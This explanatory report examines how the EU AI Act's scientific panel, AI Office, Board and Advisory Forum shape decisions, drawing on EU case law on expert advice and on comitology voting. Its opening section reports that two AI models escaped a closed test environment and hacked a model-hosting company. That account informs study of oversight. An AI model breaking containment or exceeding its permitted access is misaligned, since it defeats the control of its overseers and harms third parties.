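# Scientific panels, secretariats and expert influence in AI regulation across the EU and beyond

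## What are the bodies, and who decides what?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, divides the work of making and enforcing rules among many bodies, several of which can only advise. The best known of these advisers is a panel of 60 independent scientists. One of its main tasks is to warn the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a powerful AI model may cause large-scale harm. The panel cannot force a company to change a model, withdraw it, or answer questions.

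In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through a flaw in another firm's software and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about such losses of control. Its members then drew up questions, which the AI Office included in requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on the most versatile models, could put the questions to the companies with legal force. According to the European Commission's news item of 25 November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed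 since.

The Act, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. The Commission had set up the AI Office some months earlier so that preparations could start before the law was complete. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed the scientific panel and a larger forum of interested organisations, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Parliament and Council amended the Act in July, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August.

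### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Most of the Act sorts AI by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, and the next covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. This scheme suits a product with one purpose but fits a large language model badly, because the same model can both sort job applications and write computer code.

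The Act therefore has separate rules for the *general-purpose AI model*, which it defines as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays New York Times reporting that enforcement was unclear for the July break-out because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

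The Act defines *systemic risk* more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help with designing a pathogen, available to anyone with an internet connection, would plausibly count, while a biased tool in one company's personnel department would not, however unfair it was.

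Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the law starts with a proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. It presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or elementary calculations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Commission can also place a model in this class based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users. The company behind the model must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

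### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

EU law on food, chemicals and medicines has long separated *risk assessment*, the scientific judgement of how large a risk is, from *risk management*, the political or administrative choice of what to do about it. For example, testing whether an AI model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon is risk assessment, which scientists can do. Deciding whether to demand stronger safeguards, which would also burden the model's honest users, is risk management. The two overlap, because someone must decide how much help counts as "real" before the test can give a result, and that decision is partly a judgement about how much danger is tolerable.

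A *scientific panel* is a standing group of outside experts who supply such assessments. Here the term means the AI Act's panel unless another body is named. The *rapporteur* is the expert who leads the work on one file and drafts the opinion. A *qualified alert*, the panel's strongest instrument, is a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a particular general-purpose model under Article 90 of the Act.

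In this report, *influence* means a change in a decision that would not have happened without the advice. *Authority* means decision-makers' willingness to accept advice without re-examining it in full, because of who gave it and how they produced it. A panel can have either one without the other. If officials check every step of an alert and end up persuaded, the panel has influenced them, though they granted it little authority. It has authority but no influence when officials accept its opinion unchecked and the opinion matches what they had already planned. Influence is hard to prove, as the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show. The AI Office's own staff might have asked much the same questions, and the Commission's account does not separate theirs from the panel's.

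### Rules made at several levels

In *multilevel regulation*, national, EU and international bodies share the making and enforcement of rules. It is also *networked* when these bodies work mostly by exchanging information, attending one another's meetings and preparing texts together, without a single chain of command. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, a national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. When such a company reports a serious incident with a high-risk system to the AI Office, the Office passes the relevant facts to the authority in the company's member state. The international level is looser and consists largely of voluntary codes and joint scientific reports,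 though the AI Office has a mandate to help implement international principles such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

Much of the detail in EU law is in secondary rules that the Commission makes after the law itself is passed. One kind, the *implementing act*, sets out how to apply the law uniformly. Before the Commission can adopt one, a committee of member-state representatives usually votes on the draft, under a system called *comitology*. The AI Act called for a scientific panel, and the Commission, after a vote by the member states, set it up through an implementing act that lays down how it works. The text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

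A *delegated act* supplements the law or amends its less essential parts. No comitology committee votes on it. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments' ministers sit, have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the delegated power. Parliament and Council wrote the 10^25 threshold into the AI Act but empowered the Commission to amend it by delegated act. The Commission can therefore change the number that determines which companies carry the heaviest duties, and the scientists may advise it on the science behind the change.

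### The bodies under the AI Act

The AI Office is the central body. It can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them, and fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, but that figure covers six units, several of which promote AI research and adoption. The unit that deals with dangerous models is far smaller. Stan put it at 36 people in July 2026, and New York Times reporting relayed by Uuk put it at about 40 in September. The July amendments require "adequate resources" for the Office without naming a sum. An office of that size clearly has a use for 60 outside specialists, but it may not have time to absorb what they write.

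The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends without a vote, according to *Article 65 Establishment and Structure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board*, a reprint of the provision by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission says the Board coordinates national authorities and discusses draft guidelines, implementing acts and delegated acts. The Board's opinions do not bind the Commission, but the law requires the Commission to take "utmost account" of them in some decisions, such as whether a voluntary code of practice covers companies' legal duties.

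The AI Office is also the Board's *secretariat*, the permanent staff who prepare a body's agenda, files and drafts. Article 65 requires it to convene the Board's meetings at the chair's request and prepare the agenda. It also organises meetings and prepares documents for the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum.

The AI Board and the AI Committee are easy to confuse because national governments send people to both. The AI Committee is the Act's comitology committee and votes on the Commission's draft implementing acts. The Board may discuss a draft beforehand, but its favourable opinion cannot replace the Committee's vote.

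The scientific panel advises the AI Office, and national authorities if they ask, on how to evaluate general-purpose models, which ones to classify as posing systemic risk, and what dangers are emerging from them. Its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and most work at universities. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

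The Advisory Forum's members come from industry, civil society and academia, and they bring the experience and interests of those whom the Act affects. The Forum gives opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports 174 members, selected from more than 700 applications, for two-year terms that the Commission can renew once. FRA (2026), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, counts those 174 separately from five permanent members: itself, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the three European standardisation bodies. That makes a total of 179 organisations and people. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, in November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs, one for its commercial and one for its non-commercial members. It also discussed AI companions and AI agents, on which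 the AI Office wanted advice.

ECNL, an advocacy group with a member in the Forum, objects in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that selection ended nine months after applications had closed. Organised outside advice was therefore missing in early 2026, while the Commission worked on guidelines for high-risk systems and the legislators negotiated the July amendments. ECNL also counts only 36 registered non-profits among the 174, about a fifth. The complaint about timing seems hard to answer. The count is a rougher measure of whose interests members represent, because many trade associations are also non-profits.

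In the member states, national *market surveillance authorities* check AI systems on their own markets. An AI system is the finished product, such as a chatbot, and the model is the engine inside it. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The July amendments also put the AI Office in charge of supervising most systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, plus those in certain sensitive fields such as law enforcement and the courts. Several of these bodies are still learning what the others do. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the panel's chair and a co-chair of the Forum explained their groups' work at the Board's meeting of 18 November 2026.

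| Who advises | Who votes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | No committee of member states | Commission, through the AI Office: information requests, evaluations and fines for general-purpose models |
| AI Board; Advisory Forum on request | AI Committee | Commission: implementing acts |
| AI Board; Advisory Forum on request | No committee; Parliament or Council may object | Commission: delegated acts |
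| Scientific panel on request; AI Board coordinates | No EU committee | National market surveillance authorities: AI systems under their supervision |

### Why medicines and food are the usual comparison

The AI Act has a short record, so most of what researchers know about expert advice in the EU comes from older fields. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines that companies want to sell across the EU. Its scientific committee gives an opinion on each medicine, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food and animal feed, from additives to pesticide residues. Its Scientific Committee and panels consist of independent scientific experts (EFSA, *132nd Plenary meeting of the Scientific Committee*, 2026). The Commission and the member states decide what to permit.

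In medicines and food regulation, as under the AI Act, scientists judge a technical risk, officials hold the legal power, and companies have much of the evidence. EMA and EFSA have also produced thousands of opinions over more than two decades, so researchers can compare what the scientists advised with what the Commission did.

The comparison is weaker on where the experts sit. EMA and EFSA are agencies, each with its own legal personality, director, management board, budget and staff. By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the AI Office part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, one of the Commission's departments, and subject to that department's annual management plan. The AI Act even treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference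 to the Commission.

In food safety, one institution assesses risks and another manages them, so outsiders can see when they disagree. In AI, much of that division falls within a single office, which develops the tests for dangerous capabilities, investigates the companies, helps draft the secondary rules and prepares the panel's meetings. The panel's members are independent of the Commission, but their support staff are not. That could leave fewer people inside the Commission to defend unwelcome advice. It could also help the scientists' advice reach decision-makers faster, and there was some sign of this in the autumn of 2026, when their questions reached OpenAI and Anthropic within seven weeks of the special meeting.

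## How can advice that binds nobody change a decision?

The AI Office was free to leave the scientific panel's questions out of its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials with that freedom often follow experts anyway, and political scientists disagree about why. Giandomenico Majone attributes this deference to an expert body's independence, while Daniel Carpenter attributes it to the body's reputation. Peter Haas focuses more on how experts change what officials believe. Christina Boswell has shown that governments also collect expertise for reasons that have little to do with making decisions. EU courts have given officials a practical reason to consider expert advice, because an institution that rejects a scientific opinion may have to defend that choice before judges.

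### Four explanations

Majone starts from the problem that politicians can go back on their promises. A minister may sincerely want strict safety rules this year and want to loosen them next year, when a large employer complains or an election approaches. Companies and voters know this and discount the promise. In the EU, they may also suspect that each government will go easy on its own country's firms. Majone's remedy is for politicians to hand the matter to unelected specialists whose careers depend on their professional standing. Central banks are the usual example. By giving up some control, politicians make a *credible commitment*, a promise that others can believe because the politicians can no longer easily break it.

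Unlike a central bank, which sets interest rates, a scientific committee makes no binding decisions. In a 1997 article on the new European agencies of the time, most of which had few formal powers, Majone argued that they could regulate by information. If people trust what an agency publishes, firms and ministries adjust their behaviour without being ordered to, and people trust an agency more when it has nothing to gain from its conclusions. A government's commitment to heed a purely advisory body must then depend heavily on publicity, because a minister risks more credibility by overriding a published opinion than by burying an unpublished one.

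Fischer (2008), in *European governance still technocratic*, draws on Majone to point out that the Commission also relies heavily on outside experts because it has limited staff and money and mainly makes regulation. Officials who cannot do an analysis themselves have little basis for challenging one that experts provide.

Majone's account would be hard to defend if governments could override published advice without consequence, or if the public trusted dependent and independent bodies equally. It would also be weaker if officials followed advice on minor matters but dropped it whenever an important industry objected, because politicians need the commitment when industry objects.

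Around 1990, Haas studied how experts persuade, mostly in international environmental policy. He called a network of recognised specialists an *epistemic community* if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Such a network has the most influence when governments are uncertain. A government facing an unfamiliar problem may not know its own interests, so the experts who explain the problem also shape what the government wants. Some of them take posts in ministries or international bodies, where they can keep pressing the same view.

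Haas's main case was pollution in the Mediterranean. Governments around the sea had conflicting interests, and Algeria at first saw pollution control as a threat to its industrial development. Haas found that states adopted stronger measures where marine scientists and ecologists had gained positions in government. But a government that already cares about pollution will hire more ecologists, so the same pattern would appear even if the ecologists persuaded nobody. Haas's explanation would fail if governments with and without such experts acted at the same pace, or if officials' views stayed the same after the experts arrived. It also would not explain how a deeply divided expert group still got its way.

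In a 2009 book, Boswell studied how the British Home Office, the German federal migration office and the European Commission used research on immigration. She distinguished three uses of knowledge. In *instrumental* use, the content of the research changes the policy. In *legitimising* use, an organisation gains standing by being seen to have expertise, regardless of what is in the research. In *substantiating* use, officials cite research to support a position they already hold against someone who disputes it.

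Suppose an office asks scientists whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. If the answer changes the safeguards it demands, the use is instrumental. If the office mainly wants companies and parliamentarians to know that it has scientists, the use is legitimising. If it had already chosen the safeguards and cites the answer when a company objects, the use is substantiating. Researchers can partly distinguish these uses by checking when officials asked for the work, who read it, and whether the office put more effort into publicising it or applying it. Boswell's emphasis on symbolic uses would be less convincing if insecure organisations sought no more expertise than secure ones, or if officials routinely changed course after unwelcome findings.

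Substantiating use, in which advice supports a position already held, can still change a decision. When two departments disagree and one produces a scientific opinion, that opinion may determine which one prevails even if it changes neither department's mind.

Carpenter developed his theory in a 2010 history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In his view, an agency's power depends on what politicians, companies, scientists, journalists, the public and other audiences believe about it. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė, 2022) describes the four kinds of reputation that Carpenter identified. An agency earns a technical reputation through rigorous work, a performative one by getting the job done, a procedural one by following fair rules, and a moral one by protecting people and treating them decently. The audiences want different things, so an agency that pleases companies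 with quick decisions may alarm consumer groups.

A strong reputation makes an agency hard to overrule, because a politician who tries has to answer to everyone who trusts the agency. Reputation can also extend an agency's powers. FDA reviewers were already considering whether new drugs worked when the law required only that they be safe, and Congress made effectiveness a legal requirement in 1962. Rimkutė also cites a warning by the political scientists Anthony Bertelli and Madalina Busuioc that agencies with very strong reputations can deflect oversight and, for a while, conceal their failures.

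Carpenter's theory is hard to test because it can explain both speaking out and keeping quiet as ways for an agency to protect its reputation. A fair test would name the audience and the threat beforehand, as some studies of EFSA have tried to do, and then check whether the agency's conduct changed. Carpenter would be wrong if agencies behaved the same way whoever attacked them, or if officials deferred to an agency as readily after a public failure as before. Rimkutė concedes that researchers still know little about how exactly such threats affect what agencies do. The AI Act's panel has had little time to earn its own reputation and presumably relies mostly on the reputations of its members.

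### What the courts require of an institution that disagrees

The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers had long added to feed in low doses because it made animals grow faster on less food. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, so that related drugs would stop working in human medicine. Denmark restricted the product and submitted its evidence to the EU. The responsible scientific committee found the evidence insufficient and did not advise a withdrawal. In December 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin anyway, along with three other antibiotics.

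Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban in September 2002 (case T-13/99). The court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), sets out the argument.

The court said that authorities may act before anyone has proved a danger, but they need a real risk, which means some probability of harm. Conjecture or a wish to eliminate all risk is not enough. The court also divided the work between scientists and politicians. In the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a judgment issued the same day on the antibiotic bacitracin zinc, it explained that the political institutions decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society. They may consider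 how severe the harm would be, whether it would be reversible and whether it might appear only later. Scientists assess how likely and how serious the harm is, so that the institutions can tell whether the risk exceeds that level.

Because the decision rests on that assessment, the institutions must normally consult the competent committee, even where no legislation requires it. They may skip consultation only in exceptional circumstances and with an equally sound scientific basis. The Council banned bacitracin zinc without asking for an opinion on it, and the court let that ban stand too, because the Council already had research on other antibiotics of the same class.

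An institution that consults scientists does not have to follow their advice. *Expertise as Justification* (Weimer and Pisani, 2016) quotes the court's explanation, in a case about antibiotics, that experts have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities, and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." The court reasoned that someone has to answer for choosing how much risk society bears. Voters cannot remove a scientific expert, but the European Parliament can at least hold the Commission to account.

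To depart from an opinion, the institution must carefully and impartially examine all the relevant aspects of the case, including the reasoning behind the committee's findings. If the measure protects health, the institution may depart from the advice only for the sake of health. Under paragraph 199 of the judgment, it must also give specific reasons for disregarding the opinion, and their scientific level must be at least as high as the opinion's. It can build on the parts of the committee's reasoning that it accepts. Pfizer lost because the Council met these conditions.

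Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, reads the judgment as a review of reasoning. On his account, the judges asked whether the Council's conclusion followed from the evidence it relied on, not whether virginiamycin was dangerous, and lawyers can check that without expertise in microbiology. Paskalev adds that reasons, once public, constrain whoever gave them. EFSA had supported a genetically modified potato on two grounds: its antibiotic-resistance gene was very unlikely to spread to people, and the antibiotics concerned were of little medical importance. After the World Health Organization listed those antibiotics as very important, EFSA kept its conclusion but now maintained that either ground would be enough, which Paskalev thinks damaged its credibility. The General Court annulled the potato's authorisation in 2013 on procedural grounds, because the Commission had not put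 its revised drafts, with the new EFSA opinion, before the committees of member states.

Paskalev worries about the split between assessing a risk and managing it. When evidence is weak, a careful scientist will usually decline to say that a danger exists, but a regulator may still have good reason to act. If regulators can act only after scientists have reported a risk, the scientists' caution about making claims will stop regulators from taking precautions. He therefore welcomes the *Pfizer* judgment, which he reads as allowing decision-makers to weigh the evidence themselves.

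Decision-makers seem reluctant to use that permission. Weimer and Pisani observe that EU institutions still justify decisions about risk almost entirely in scientific terms, although everyone accepts that science alone cannot settle them. They find two ideas of administration behind this. In one, experts supply facts, the Commission applies the legislation to those facts, and courts check the result, so scientific advice leaves little room for politics. In the other, the Commission may weigh scientific advice alongside ethical and economic concerns. The first is easier to defend in court. The Commission can attach a favourable opinion to its decision, but to depart from an opinion, officials, few of whom are specialists, must write a scientific argument that can stand up to a committee of specialists. Even without the commitments Majone describes or the audiences Carpenter describes, this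 extra work would push officials towards following the advice.

### When the advice itself is wrong

In November 2002, about eleven weeks after deciding *Pfizer*, the Court of First Instance ruled on appetite suppressants in *Artegodan v Commission* (T-74/00 and joined cases). In 1996 the EU's committee on medicines had recommended keeping these drugs on the market with changes to their product information. It accepted that they carried a risk of a rare and often fatal lung disease, but patients lost two to five kilograms on average in the short term. In 1999 the committee reversed its position, and in March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the drugs.

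The legislation already required the Commission to annex a detailed explanation if its draft decision departed from the committee's opinion. In this case the Commission had followed the opinion, so the companies challenged the opinion too. The court reasoned that the Commission could not assess medicines itself and so had to consult the committee. Although the opinion did not bind the Commission, it carried such weight that it had to be lawful, and a legal flaw in it would make the Commission's decision unlawful as well.

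Judges could not replace the committee's scientific view with their own, but they could check whether the committee had worked properly, whether its opinion was consistent, and whether its conclusions had a comprehensible link to the evidence. The committee also had to name the main reports it relied on and explain any significant departure from the companies' expert reports. The court applied this duty most strictly where the science was uncertain.

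The committee's change of mind failed this examination. Neither its data on the drugs' effects nor the known risks had changed since 1996. The committee had simply begun to require long-term weight loss, citing a new consensus among doctors. The court held that a new consensus could not justify withdrawing an authorised medicine unless it rested on new data or information. This was a secondary ground for annulling the decisions. The main ground was that the Commission had lacked the power to make them, and in 2003 the Court of Justice upheld the result on that ground alone. The lower court's passages on scientific opinions are nonetheless influential.

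In the titanium dioxide litigation, a scientific error did decide the case. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys. In 2016 the French health agency ANSES proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment at the European Chemicals Agency supported the milder classification of suspected carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in 2019 for certain powders. Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued.

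*Titanium dioxide*, an analysis by the law firm Altius, describes one study, by Heinrich and colleagues, as decisive for the committee's opinion. In that study, some rats exposed to titanium dioxide dust developed lung tumours. Rats can get tumours from many kinds of dust if they breathe in more than their lungs can clear, so the committee had to work out how full the lungs had been. It converted the mass of the dust into a volume using the density of single particles. But the particles clump together, and the gaps in a clump make it less dense than a single particle, so the same mass takes up more room. The General Court found in 2022 that the committee had failed to consider this properly, and that the Commission had made the same error by relying on the opinion.

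France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide*, but the court upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. In its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the court said the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the committee's density figure was appropriate, which was a scientific question. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account, and that was enough to annul the classification.

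The line between those two findings is thin, because a judge has to understand some of the science to know that clumping is relevant. The legal scholar Bailleux reads the court's distinctions as a reluctance to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. Still, the Commission had followed its experts and lost because of a mistake in their work. Under *Pfizer*, institutions already had to check that an opinion's reasoning is full, consistent and relevant. Officials do not have to redo the science, but they take a legal risk if they accept an opinion merely because of who wrote it.

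A favourable opinion does not always oblige the Commission to act. The Court of First Instance once held the Community liable because the Commission had not proposed rules on residues of the hormone progesterone after a veterinary committee recommended clearing it. In 2005 the Court of Justice found that reasoning inadequate. According to a summary on the legal database Lexploria, the lower court had not explained why the Commission had to follow the committee's opinion when other sources disagreed.

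This law depends on someone bringing a case. Pfizer, the drug companies and the pigment makers could sue because an EU measure had harmed their business. A company that the Commission fined or ordered to restrict an AI model could do the same, and its lawyers would presumably search any scientific advice behind the decision for gaps. If the AI Office read a qualified alert and took no action, there would be no measure for a company to challenge. Members of the public who feared the model would struggle to bring a case, because EU law generally requires private parties to show that an act concerns them directly and, in most cases, individually. The duty to give reasons is therefore likely to protect companies from badly argued intervention more than it protects scientists from being ignored.

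### How researchers measure influence

In 1997 Jacques Santer, then President of the Commission, said that it had never ignored a scientific recommendation. Fischer quotes the remark and infers that the old food committees had great influence, since the Commission usually followed them. The inference is natural but unsafe, because identifying influence requires knowing what the regulator would have done without the advice. An *agreement rate*, the share of opinions that a regulator follows, does not show this, though it is easy to calculate and to compare between years or agencies, and EMA's is very high.

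The share of opinions a regulator follows does not show how many decisions the advice changed. In a hypothetical case, a regulator receives 100 opinions in a year and follows 95. It would have made 90 of those 95 decisions without any advice, because the answer was obvious or its own staff had run similar tests, so the advice changed 5 decisions. A second regulator also follows 95 of 100 opinions but would have made only 35 of those decisions unaided. Its agreement rate is the same, but its experts changed 60 decisions.

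The five rejected opinions may also have had some effect. Perhaps the regulator meant to approve a product outright, received advice to refuse it, and approved it with a warning label. The statistics would count that opinion as rejected, even though it changed the decision. So the advice in the first example changed at least five decisions and at most ten.

So far the example assumes that experts write what they think. They may instead anticipate what the regulator wants. Some hope for reappointment. Others believe that a softened opinion will do more good than a rejected one, or fear that open defeats will damage the committee's reputation. Suppose that the experts in the first example privately disagreed with the regulator on 30 files and softened their opinion on 20 of them:

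| Files | Experts' private view | Published opinion | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Agrees with the regulator's plan | Supports the plan | Follows it |
| 20 | Disagrees with the plan | Softened to support the plan | Follows it |
| 5 | Disagrees with the plan | Opposes the plan | Changes the plan and follows it |
| 5 | Disagrees with the plan | Opposes the plan | Rejects it |

The agreement rate is still 95%, yet the regulator acted on the experts' real view in only 75 cases. To an outsider, the experts would seem to have won five of ten disputes, but they actually won five of 30. In 20 cases, the regulator influenced the experts instead.

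Anticipation can also hide expert influence, because regulators learn what their experts will accept. Suppose staff reached 15 of the 90 "unaided" decisions only because they had learned the standard from earlier opinions. Ignoring this year's opinions would change only five decisions, but abolishing the committee would eventually change 20 a year. Companies learn too, and a firm that drops a weak application before the experts can reject it is never counted. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are estimating the effect of removing one opinion or of removing the committee.

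Researchers can get closer to the regulator's original plan by comparing the draft written before the advice with the final version and looking for changes that match what the experts recommended. If the AI Office had written its own list of questions for OpenAI and Anthropic before the panel's special meeting, that list would show a good deal about what the panel added. The method misses conversations held before the first draft, and counting changed words can mislead, since replacing "may" with "must" can matter more than rewriting a page.

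*Process tracing* reconstructs a single decision from minutes, emails and interviews. The researcher looks for evidence that would distinguish between possible explanations. If the advice changed the decision, officials must have received it before they changed their minds, so a memo written before the advice arrived that already contains the new position is strong evidence against influence. A note in which an official abandons a plan and cites the opinion is strong evidence for it. Process tracing is the best way to detect anticipation, because early drafts and interviews can show experts softening their views. But it is slow, and a researcher who traces a few famous disputes will learn little about routine decisions.

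Researchers can study influence more broadly by surveying officials, experts and companies about whose advice matters. Surveys can detect informal influence that leaves no documents. But they also measure reputation, since people tend to credit a prestigious committee with decisions it did not affect. Officials may prefer to say they followed the science, and experts may overrate their own importance. Answers are more useful when researchers ask about a specific decision and compare what the different sides remember.

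A regulator could supply better evidence with little effort if its staff wrote down a provisional decision before opening each opinion. These records would give a fair estimate of the 90 decisions it would have reached alone. Researchers would still need the experts' early drafts to find the 20 softened opinions.

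## Do experts or governments prevail in EU comitology?

An EU institution that rejects a scientific opinion must give reasons of equal scientific quality, but a national government voting on the same question in a comitology committee need not give any. Its representative can oppose a draft because the evidence looks weak, because a domestic industry would lose money or because an election is near, and the vote counts the same. Expert advice that the Commission has accepted can therefore still fail in the committee, and researchers have argued since the 1990s about how far governments use that freedom.

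### How the examination procedure works

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) provides for two procedures. Under the advisory procedure, the Commission must take "the utmost account" of a committee's opinion but can still go against it. Under the examination procedure, the committee can block the Commission. Legislators normally choose the examination procedure for rules of general scope and for measures on health, safety or the environment, and they chose it for the AI Act.

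The procedure starts with a draft from the Commission. A Commission official chairs the committee without a vote and normally sends out the draft at least 14 days before the meeting. Until the committee gives its opinion, any member may suggest amendments and the chair may present a new version. The chair must seek the solution with the widest support and tell members how their suggestions were handled. Governments probably have much of their influence at this stage, because the Commission will change the draft before the vote if it expects to lose. The chair can also hold the vote in writing, and members who do not respond by the deadline count as agreeing.

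The committee votes by the qualified majority that the EU treaties prescribe for the Council, which is at least 55% of the member states (currently 15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If a qualified majority supports the draft, the opinion is positive and the Commission must adopt the draft. If a qualified majority opposes it, the opinion is negative and the Commission may not adopt it. The Commission can then submit an amended draft to the same committee within two months or take the original to an appeal committee within one month.

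Often neither side reaches a qualified majority, so the committee delivers "no opinion". The Commission may then adopt the draft or drop it, unless the draft concerns taxation, financial services or the health or safety of humans, animals or plants, the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, or a simple majority of the member states (14 of 27) opposes the draft. In those cases, the Commission must amend the draft, appeal or give up.

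The appeal committee also consists of member-state representatives under a Commission chair, though governments are meant to send more senior people. It normally meets two to six weeks after the referral and votes by the same qualified majority. A positive opinion again obliges the Commission to adopt the draft, and a negative one forbids it. If the appeal committee delivers no opinion either, the Commission may adopt the draft, even if it concerns health and 14 governments voted against it. The legislators wrote in a recital to the regulation that on sensitive subjects such as food safety the Commission will, as far as possible, avoid going against a "predominant position" in the appeal committee, though a split committee may not have one.

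### How abstentions leave the choice to the Commission

Suppose 11 governments representing 33% of the population vote for a draft, ten representing 32% vote against, and six representing 35% abstain. The draft does not concern health or any other subject on the list of exceptions.

| What the six undecided governments do | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 11 states, 33% | 10 states, 32% | No opinion: the Commission may adopt |
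| Vote for | 17 states, 68% | 10 states, 32% | Positive opinion: the Commission must adopt |
| Vote against | 11 states, 33% | 16 states, 67% | Negative opinion: the Commission may not adopt |

The thresholds are shares of all member states, including those that abstain, so an abstention makes it harder for either side to win. The six governments could have decided the vote either way. Abstaining lets them tell campaigners at home that they did not support the draft and tell the industry that they did not oppose it, while the Commission makes the decision and takes the blame.

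If four of the six had voted against, 14 governments would have opposed the draft, and the Commission could not have adopted it straight away. But if all the governments had then voted the same way in the appeal committee, the result would again have been no opinion, and the Commission could have adopted the draft. Governments therefore need a qualified majority to block a draft, because a bare majority can only delay it.

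The Commission has complained about this arrangement although it gains power from it. In February 2017 it proposed to ignore abstentions in the appeal committee and to publish how each government voted there. It said it wanted "wider political accountability and ownership" of sensitive decisions. The reform had stalled by May 2019, according to *The political use of expertise in EU decision-making* (Robert, 2019), a study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. Ignoring abstentions would not have settled the example above, because the supporters would have had 11 of the 21 remaining states (52%) and 51% of those states' population. Publishing the votes might have done more, since abstaining is attractive mainly when few people notice.

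### Deliberation or bargaining?

The voting rules matter less if committee members are trying to persuade one another. The legal scholar Christian Joerges and the political scientist Jürgen Neyer began studying comitology in 1995 and published two articles in 1997 setting out a theory they called *deliberative supranationalism* (Joerges and Neyer 2006). They had studied food regulation, where much the same officials from national ministries and agencies met repeatedly. In their view, these officials come to trust one another and to share standards for what counts as a good argument. A delegate in such a group cannot get far by pointing out that a rule would hurt a national industry and has to offer reasons the others can accept.

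Political scientists such as Mark Pollack and Fabio Franchino started from the governments' motives. Governments find it useful to delegate rule-making to the Commission, but they worry that it will pursue its own aims. On this view, they created the committees to monitor the Commission, their representatives follow instructions from home, and the outcome is a bargain between national interests within the limits of the voting rule. The EU institutions have behaved as if the rules mattered, fighting for decades over which procedure should apply to which law.

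The two sides do not always mean the same people by "experts". The deliberators in Joerges and Neyer's account include national civil servants with technical knowledge, who vote and report to a minister. Independent scientists advise the Commission before it writes a draft, but they do not vote or report to a minister. Krapohl (2003) found that the bargaining account concentrates on committees in which governments oversee the Commission, while the deliberative account concentrates on those in which experts advise it.

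Blom-Hansen and Brandsma (2009), in *The EU comitology system*, surveyed the Danish and Dutch representatives on nearly all the committees active in 2006. They concluded that both descriptions were accurate, and that which one fitted better depended on what a committee dealt with. *The EU Comitology System* (Brandsma and Blom-Hansen, 2008) describes the survey. The researchers asked ministries to identify the most experienced or important representative on each committee, and 161 of 191 Danish and 133 of 167 Dutch officials responded. Respondents rated how technical their committee's cases were, how much the cases mattered to particular countries, and how the Commission behaved.

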